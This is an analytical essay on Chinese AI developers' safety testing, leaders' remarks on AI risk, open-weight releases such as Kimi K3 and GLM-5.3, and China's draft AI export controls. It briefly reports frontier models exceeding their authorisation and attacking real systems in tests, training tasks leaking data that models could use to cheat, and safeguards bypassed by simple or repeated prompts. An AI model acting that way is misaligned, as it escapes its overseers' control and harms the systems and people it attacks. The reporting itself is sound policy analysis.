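Chinese companies may well do more testing than they reveal. They already submit test questions and other material to the CAC when they register a service, and almost none of it is public. Regulators could also privately ask for tests of dangerous abilities. Zhang Linghan, the law professor, told an interviewer that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI, she said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". If that is right, the government may learn of a dangerous result without outsiders knowing.

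Publishing a bad result could also alarm customers, draw attention from the CAC or give American officials another reason to restrict a Chinese product. An executive who considered safety testing important might still keep the results private. A company's silence is therefore much weaker evidence about its testing than about its safety framework, because frameworks exist partly to inform the public.

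Officials are building more tests of their own. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that would cover problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Because these risks are familiar, companies preparing for the benchmark would not necessarily test for more extreme ones.

There is also good reason to think that companies do less than they promise. CMLKevin and Sun say laboratory employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers working on capabilities, and that people in the industry widely regard slowing development as too costly. They cite Xiaomi as an example of what this neglect can produce. The company published some of the tasks it uses to train its models, and two-thirds of them included records of earlier code changes that leaked information a model could use to cheat.

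A shortage of computing power may add to the problem. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and testing an agent thoroughly on long tasks uses some of the same machines as training. A company short of chips would be tempted to shorten the tests. This is more an inference than a documented cause, and a shortage can't excuse every gap, because writing a framework takes hardly any computing power.

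The lack of a penalty probably matters more. Companies don't have to prove that they have a safety team or that they tested a model before launch. Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, came close to admitting this weakness in an article for Xinhua in October 2026. Hu called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and new tests after major updates. Hu also wanted companies to carry out their safety commitments so that the requirements did not remain on paper.

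Hu also said that CAICT had tried to reproduce recent incidents in which models escaped their limits. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu cautioned that such cases don't show that AI is generally out of control, and admitted that China's methods for testing models during development still needed work. Because CAICT promotes the pledge, the article is stronger evidence of a gap than similar criticism from a foreign rival would be.

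### How American companies have kept similar promises

American companies have done much better at publishing frameworks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. Two of the five reported that they had substantially carried theirs out. Worldwide, at least 12 companies had frameworks by then, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

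Companies publish safety frameworks partly out of goodwill and partly because governments require them. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the European Union has its own rules. The Future of Life Institute linked the newer and fuller frameworks to these deadlines. Chinese companies have faced no such requirement at home, so comparing them with foreign companies partly measures what each government requires. The institute attributed Zhipu's rating more to Chinese regulation than to leadership by the company. It also quoted a judgement that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

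American companies have been less reliable about the harder promise to stop development. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called this a retreat. The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI received an F despite having a framework.

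In a fair comparison, the leading American companies are therefore ahead on testing and openness, but they have not kept every promise. Because their frameworks are public, reviewers could compare the new text with the old and notice the retreat. Zhipu also promised at Seoul not to release a model whose risks it could not control, but it has not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept that promise.

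## What company leaders and researchers say in different venues

On 7 November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most or all human work within twenty years. DeepSeek has signed a safety pledge but published no safety framework, so remarks like this are among the few pieces of evidence of what its staff think. How much weight they deserve depends partly on the venue, because different mistakes can hurt a speaker at a state conference, a product event, an engineers' panel and a share offering.

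### Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen

Chen shared the stage with the chief executives of five other companies, including the robot maker Unitree. Asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress, Chen said AI would help greatly in the short term, but could threaten jobs in five to ten years and take over the rest of people's work in ten to twenty. He said technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender". He was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about what it could do to society, according to the Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

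Since its breakthrough that January, DeepSeek had made only one other public appearance, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi on television. The safety tests in its *Nature* article that September mostly dealt with harmful answers. Chen talked about jobs and society but, in the reported remarks, did not mention loss of control.

Several outlets covered the warning, but their reports were not independent. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), from Hong Kong's government-run broadcaster, opened with Reuters' sentence word for word. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*, from a Chinese business site, opened with a close paraphrase of it. Reuters' translation has AI taking over "the rest of work humans perform", while TMTPost's has "most human work", so an analyst should not rely much on the exact wording.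 TechCentral's headline attributed the warning to DeepSeek, although Chen had given it as his own view.

DigiTimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, which drew on other reports, including one from the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, adds that Chen wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear. Thorbecke (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that the warning deserved attention because DeepSeek speaks so rarely and Beijing had spent years trying to suppress the subject. The Chinese coverage counts against the claim about Beijing, at least for job losses that are still years away.

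### Eddie Wu in Hangzhou and Wuzhen

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, spoke at the same conference on the same day. Six weeks earlier he had given a much bolder speech at Alibaba's own cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou. Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* called that speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

Wu described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then assists them, then surpasses them. In the third stage, models would build their own training infrastructure and upgrade their own designs. Wu presented this self-improvement as a reason to build more data centres, whereas TC260 warned a year later that it might move beyond human control. Wu also asked how people would live alongside something more intelligent than themselves, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." The full translation in Geopolitechs'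 *Alibaba CEO* contains no warning about safety.

Wu also confirmed a plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years, and Alibaba's shares rose. An editor introducing Afra's column found Wu sincere but thought the market's appetite for AI spending best explained the speech. A listed company could get into serious trouble for inventing a spending plan, but probably not for making an undated forecast of superintelligence. The speech is therefore good evidence of what Alibaba meant to build, but weak evidence of what Wu believes about the dangers.

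The Wuzhen text comes from Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*.

| | Hangzhou, 24 September | Wuzhen, 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Developers, customers and investors | Officials and invited guests |
| Government policy | Not mentioned | Praises the State Council's "AI+" plan near the start |
| Superintelligence | The path is "becoming clearer before our eyes" | "Far in the future" |
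| Benefits | Medicine, clean energy, interstellar travel | Access for elderly people, children and disabled people |
| Dangers | None | None, apart from a closing wish for a "secure" future |

In front of officials, Wu made superintelligence sound more distant, but he did not sound more worried about it. Zhang edited the Wuzhen transcript for length, so Wu may have said more. Still, the change suits the audience, because the AI+ plan, as Matt Sheehan has pointed out, focuses on using roughly today's AI and does not cite AGI as the driver of change.

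### An engineers' panel in Beijing

At a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, some of China's best-known model builders spoke frankly about their weaknesses. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap with American models may still be widening, an awkward admission for a company that had just sold shares in Hong Kong. Asked whether a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called it "a dangerous question", then put the chance at 20 per cent.

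When the moderator asked what the next big technical advance would be, Lin suggested models that decide for themselves what to do, and also raised their dangers without being asked. Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* quotes him as saying that they would bring "a risk that's even bigger than content safety: behavioral safety". He worried more about models doing harmful things than saying them, and imagined one throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He still considered such models a critical next step.

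Lin ranked what a chatbot says, which is Chinese regulators' main concern, below another concern, and he had little obvious to gain from doing so. His remark is better evidence of personal concern than a signature on a pledge, though he described no test or safeguard at Alibaba. It also shows that one company can sound quite different depending on who speaks for it, since Wu was selling Alibaba's services and Lin was talking to other engineers.

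Someone who relied on summaries would have missed Lin's remark on safety. ChinaTalk cut the transcript by half and left the remark out. The automatically generated summary in Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026) mentions only a prediction that future models will have "enhanced safety alignment".

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, brought up fear but rejected it, quoting a response from his company's Kimi model that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. In his closing speech, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told company leaders that they could leave machine consciousness for later but had to consider alignment and governance now. He thought it more important to govern researchers and users than machines.

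### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Zhipu and MiniMax, another developer of large models, both prepared prospectuses for Hong Kong share offerings in late 2025. A company and its directors can be liable for false or misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes these documents reliable specifically about risks that could cost shareholders money.

MiniMax began the list of risks in its draft with its losses, which came to US$512 million in the first nine months of 2025. The second risk was copyright. Disney and other studios had sued over its video generator, and MiniMax calculated a worst case of US$75 million, based on about 500 works at up to US$150,000 each. It then listed competition and misuse. It admitted that "we cannot control our users' usage of our foundation models", and warned that illegal or obscene output could lead to lawsuits, government restrictions and a damaged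 reputation.

The risks Zhipu listed included rivals making its models obsolete, dependence on other companies' computing power, and new Chinese AI rules that could be expensive to follow. Zhipu had promised at Seoul to hold back dangerous models, and here it treated safety regulation partly as a threat to its business, though both statements can be honest. It planned to spend about 70 per cent of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models and the rest on its model platform, business partnerships and general expenses. The research money could fund safety work, but Zhipu set aside no separate amount for it.

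Investors can sue a company that hid a serious risk, but they have little reason to sue one that listed a risk that never materialised. Lawyers therefore include almost every plausible risk in a prospectus, so a general paragraph on misuse shows very little about what executives fear. Leaving out a danger would be more informative, but only about whether the company expected it to affect the share price. An executive could fear that AI might escape human control in fifteen years and still see no reason to tell investors.

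### Replies to the call for a slowdown

Among Chinese company leaders, Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the clearest reply to the September 2026 appeal by American executives to slow AI development. *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), from the technology outlet Kuai Keji, reports that Xu thought people in China probably felt AI's risks much less strongly than the American industry did. He said Chinese developers first had to catch up, and that they would reach the same judgement as the Americans once their models were advanced enough for them to sense the dangers.

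Xu had a commercial reason to argue for speed, because Huawei sells AI chips. But he could have made that argument without admitting that Chinese models were behind or that concern was weak. He could have called the appeal an American trick, as Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) did when it accused the executives of protecting their market dominance. His answer is therefore fairly good evidence that concern is low in the companies he deals with. It also implies that Chinese companies would start to worry only after building models as dangerous as the American ones.

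The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax seem not to have replied prominently, though any of them may have answered in a less visible setting. They had good reason to avoid the subject. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had also urged Washington to curb China's AI capabilities. A Chinese executive who praised the appeal might have seemed to support restrictions on his own company, and would have contradicted the foreign ministry, which had criticised it within two days. Attacking the appeal would have been safe at home but might have put off foreign customers who care about safety.

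The people who rejected a slowdown in Hong Kong that December were scientists speaking at an academic forum, though the headline of Kanchwala (2026), *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, calls them leaders. Faisal quotes Gao Wen as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Gao heads a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, so his answer is better evidence of opinion among state advisers than of opinion at the companies.

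### Reading silence

Executives may say nothing about AI risk because they fear punishment, are protecting business secrets, or are not interested in the subject. Each reason should produce different evidence.

| Reason | What else an analyst would expect |
|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | The executive avoids other sensitive subjects too, and speaks more freely once the leadership has raised the topic |
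| Commercial secrecy | The company withholds results on unreleased models but publishes some after launch |
| Lack of interest | The executive talks openly about other awkward subjects and rarely mentions risk even when it is safe to do so |

Executives have reason to be afraid. Afra describes how Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in 2020, after which the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Big companies then began to talk about compliance instead of grand visions of the future. In 2021 even a Tang dynasty poem led to trouble when Meituan's founder posted it online and readers took it as criticism of the state.

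Liang probably has more to lose than most, because the government has made DeepSeek a symbol of China's resistance to American sanctions. A gloomy remark from him would attract far more attention than one from Chen, which may be why DeepSeek sent a researcher to Wuzhen. The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had limited some employees' foreign travel, which could also help explain its low profile, though not why it had skipped major conferences inside China as well.

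Some absences have ordinary causes. According to the Chinese account, DeepSeek did not attend the January summit "for reasons everyone knows". ChinaTalk's editors explain that the company was busy finishing a new model, though a foreign reader might suspect politics. Secrecy is a better explanation for missing test results than for missing opinions, because Liang could say that he worried about loss of control without revealing anything about DeepSeek's next model.

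Lack of interest probably explains most of the other executives' silence about danger better than fear does. Speakers at the January summit freely discussed China's chip shortage and aversion to risk, but only Lin and Zhang Bo said much about danger. Afra likewise found that Chinese founders cared more about products than about debates over superintelligence. Fear also became a weaker explanation once Xi himself had raised loss of control, and Xu still described a weak sense of danger after that.

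### Whether a gloomy remark is worth more

Chen's warning seems informative because it was unexpected. Companies usually advertise AI's benefits, and the question had invited Chen to do the same. Suppose a researcher who worried about jobs would volunteer such a warning 10 per cent of the time, and one who didn't would do so 2 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 5, which is high for a few sentences on a stage. (These figures are invented.)

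But the organisers in Wuzhen choose their guests, and they may have wanted a warning. If they had asked for one, a worried researcher might have agreed 60 per cent of the time and an unworried one 50 per cent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Chen's message would have suited the organisers fairly well. He put the worst effects ten to twenty years away, praised the technology and said companies had a duty to protect society, which the state also asks of them. Zhang Bo had already warned about neural networks at the same conference three years earlier. Predicting that AI will do everyone's work also helps promote a company that makes AI.

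Wu's speech is the best evidence that Chen's warning wasn't scripted. Wu spoke at the same conference on the same day and was cheerful throughout, so the organisers clearly didn't require every speaker to be gloomy. They might still have wanted a mix of cheerful and gloomy speeches, or known Chen's views when they invited him. Chen probably meant what he said about jobs, and the true ratio is probably between the two invented ones.

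That conclusion covers one researcher and one subject. Lin's remark is more useful to anyone interested in loss of control, because he was speaking at an event for engineers about what AI systems might do by themselves. Neither remark shows what the speaker's employer will do. DeepSeek could give better evidence by taking Chen's advice and publishing a list of the jobs it expects its models to replace.

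## Open-weight models, their stated risks and their release

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot withdraw it. Chinese companies have won users and influence abroad this way, so holding back a model would usually mean giving up some of that advantage. If they did so because the model was dangerous, that would be better evidence of concern than a pledge or a speech. But a company can also keep its weights private to make customers pay for access, and a government can restrict exports to protect know-how or to have something to offer in negotiations with Washington. The events of 2026 offer some evidence for each of these motives.

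### The risks that Chinese experts describe

In May 2026 a court under China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable where scholars discussed open-source AI. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can recall published weights or see where modified copies have gone, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security.

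Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would cover any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. None of this is official policy, though by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to ordinary readers.

A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing a model's weights changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and that the United States, which has enough computing power, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but weaker for criminals, who can rent computers and may not have access to the best American models.

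Officials have worried about who might obtain powerful AI, as well as about the back doors that Wang Zhiwei of the CAC mentioned in September. In October the commerce ministry warned, in published answers to reporters, that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it against infrastructure, defence or government systems. The warning suggests that Beijing shares some of the American worry about terrorists and criminals that Bessent described in May.

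### What Xi endorsed

In July, Xi told an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in the translation used by The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Many foreign readers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models.

The phrase Xi used, "open source and openness" (开源开放), is broader than that. Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), traces it in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. It covers sharing research and technology in general, and Xinhua had used it in March for the design of AI chips. Colville thinks it is vague enough for Beijing to stop applying it to frontier models if necessary. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* (Webster 2026) adds that Xi's first proposal was about openness and his second about security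 and control. It concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

Beijing has strong reasons to want open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing the weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models. Government offices and the armed forces can also run the models offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Abroad, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries which adopt the models will "naturally accept" the Chinese standards that come with them.

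The companies are more divided. Li Zixuan of Zhipu has said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because Americans "just don't accept your API" (paid access to a model on the company's own servers). At Moonshot, researchers favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

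### The consultations and Kimi K3

Xi's endorsement came while officials were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to talk about restricting access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The state planning agency was also involved, and the talks covered both open and closed models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

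Officials at the meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That proposal fits a wish to protect know-how much better than a fear of misuse, because it would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Safety may still have been part of the discussion. A speaker on the Trivium China Podcast thought the state was weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and control.

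Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, and published its weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for one kind of coding. A joint American and British government analysis, which Webster quotes, found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". The analysis also rated the leading Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks.

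The Chinese government could have stopped the release, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. They may also have thought they had time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, American companies will probably encounter it first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. That plan depends on Chinese models trailing American ones by long enough for Beijing to act. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones at cyberattacks by as little as four months, compared with six to ten months the year before.

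Two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, though it had kept the previous version closed. The announcement may have been a response to Xi, K3 or both. Webster notes that Alibaba and Moonshot both sought a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to these models, so they had a way to earn money from open-weight models.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

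Z.ai is the clearest example of a Chinese company withholding weights for a stated safety reason. It introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August without releasing the weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after missing the date it had announced.

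The stated reason for the delay is believable. Z.ai reported that its model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting software flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version, and scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on a test of finding flaws. A company that wanted only to advertise its model could have published these results without a delay.

But Z.ai lost little by the delay. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that customers could already use the model through a paid subscription. Offering it this way first is consistent with caution, since Z.ai can watch for misuse on its own servers and cut off an attacker. It also meant that anyone who wanted the model during those two weeks had to pay Z.ai.

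The licence looks more commercial. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review, and only if they want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Large cloud companies compete with Z.ai for paying customers and are much less likely than a criminal group to use the model for attacks. A review could still be useful if it made those companies monitor their many users.

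A month after the release, Anthropic researchers tested the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits from this comparison. But an American government testing centre had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai's two extra weeks show that it took the danger seriously enough to wait, but it still released the weights before the safeguards worked.

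Moonshot acted later. Concordia AI reported Moonshot's curbs on cyberattacks on 29 October, three months after Moonshot had published K3's weights. The curbs earn Moonshot no money and protect no secrets, so fear of misuse best explains them, although Moonshot may have feared the blame more than the harm. They can apply only to Moonshot's own service and future models, because anyone who downloaded K3 in July still has it.

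### The draft export controls of October

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026). The draft rules for AI vary greatly by type of export.

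| Treatment in the draft | Main AI examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | AI that generates and alters malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Licence required | The core technology of the largest or most capable models; models trained on "important data"; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; some AI chip designs |
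| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| Not covered | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use through an API, website or app; lightweight versions that run on a user's device |

A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any of three conditions: at least 2 trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above the parameter limit. K3 is exempt because it is already public, but the exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

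The public could comment until 15 November. The list appears to have still been a draft in early December, but one part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They must also register exports already under way, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

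Registration has not been much of an obstacle. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from the CCTV commentary account, reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. The commentary was meant to reassure readers that China was not closing its doors, but it named two companies that could have contradicted it, which gives the claim some credibility.

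### Which motive the draft fits

The commerce ministry put safety first when it explained the AI controls. It justified them with phrases from Xi's July speech about "inherent and secondary risks" and keeping AI under human control. But CCTV reported that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, before the speech, so they were probably attaching Xi's words to an existing plan.

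The ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code is the rule that best fits a fear of misuse, though Beijing might also want to keep a useful weapon to itself. Much of the rest looks meant to protect know-how. A large model needs a licence whether or not it can do anything dangerous, and the registration rule covers foreign takeovers. Rong traces the concern about takeovers to Manus, an AI agent whose developers moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) openly described the draft as a way to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

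Bargaining with Washington may have affected the draft's timing. The draft appeared a few weeks after Xi's visit to the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The comment period ended four days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. But the ministry said the draft was not aimed at any country, and officials had started work on it months earlier. If Beijing later relaxes the controls in exchange for American concessions on chips or tariffs, bargaining will look much more important.

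Revenue is the least convincing motive for the draft's new restrictions, but it helps explain the exemptions, which let Chinese companies keep selling access to their best models abroad through websites and APIs.

The best way to tell whether officials fear misuse or want to protect know-how is to check whether they restrict models for their dangerous abilities or for their value. Officials who feared misuse would stop the release of a small model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Officials protecting know-how would instead stop a huge, valuable model, even if it was no better at attacks than its rivals. The limits on parameters and computing power would restrict only the huge model.

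GLM-5.3 resembles the first model. It has 753 billion parameters, far below the 2 trillion limit. The draft might still cover it because of its ranking or its ability to find flaws, but a new open-source release would normally get an automatic licence. If officials were mainly worried about misuse, they would probably control open releases more strictly than foreign sales, because a seller at least knows who the buyer is, while nobody knows who downloads published weights. The exemption fits better with protecting know-how, since weights don't reveal a company's training data or methods. If officials decided that a general-purpose model fell under the ban on malicious code and stopped its developer from publishing it, that would be strong evidence that they were restricting dangerous capability.

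### Whether openness makes AI safer

Supporters of open weights could reply that publishing a model is a safety measure. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission, as Fangcun did when it tested DeepSeek's agents. Defenders can also use open models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written 40 years ago. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders.

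Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't restore them. With some models, attackers don't even need to remove them. The British institute found that testers could get past DeepSeek's refusals on cyberattacks by asking a few more times. Inspection also helps less than it does with ordinary software, because if a tester finds a dangerous ability in an open model, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have.

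Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on who gets the model first. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so defenders need time to repair the flaws they find. A developer could give trusted defenders the model some months before publishing the weights, which would keep most of the benefits of openness. Z.ai took a small step in that direction by waiting two weeks to publish its weights, but all its subscribers had access during that time, not just defenders.

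### What caution has cost

So far China has given up very little for the sake of caution about open weights. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks, during which it could still sell access. Moonshot accepted some limits on its users after the weights were public. The government has added a registration step, which two leading companies completed within days, and it proposes to approve new open releases automatically. No Chinese company is known to have permanently withheld a frontier model's weights because of what the model could do, and no regulator is known to have ordered one to.

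In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, giving up sales that Z.ai kept. Only selected organisations could use the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with it. Anthropic later released a version with reduced capabilities to the public. But the restriction also brought Anthropic a great deal of attention, and a company that sells closed models does not lose the foreign adoption that a Chinese developer gives up by withholding weights.

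That decision was also a company's own, so it doesn't show that the American government is more cautious than the Chinese one. Washington has no legal tool to control published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models. But a ban based on a model's nationality would raise the same doubt about motive as a Chinese licence based on a model's size.
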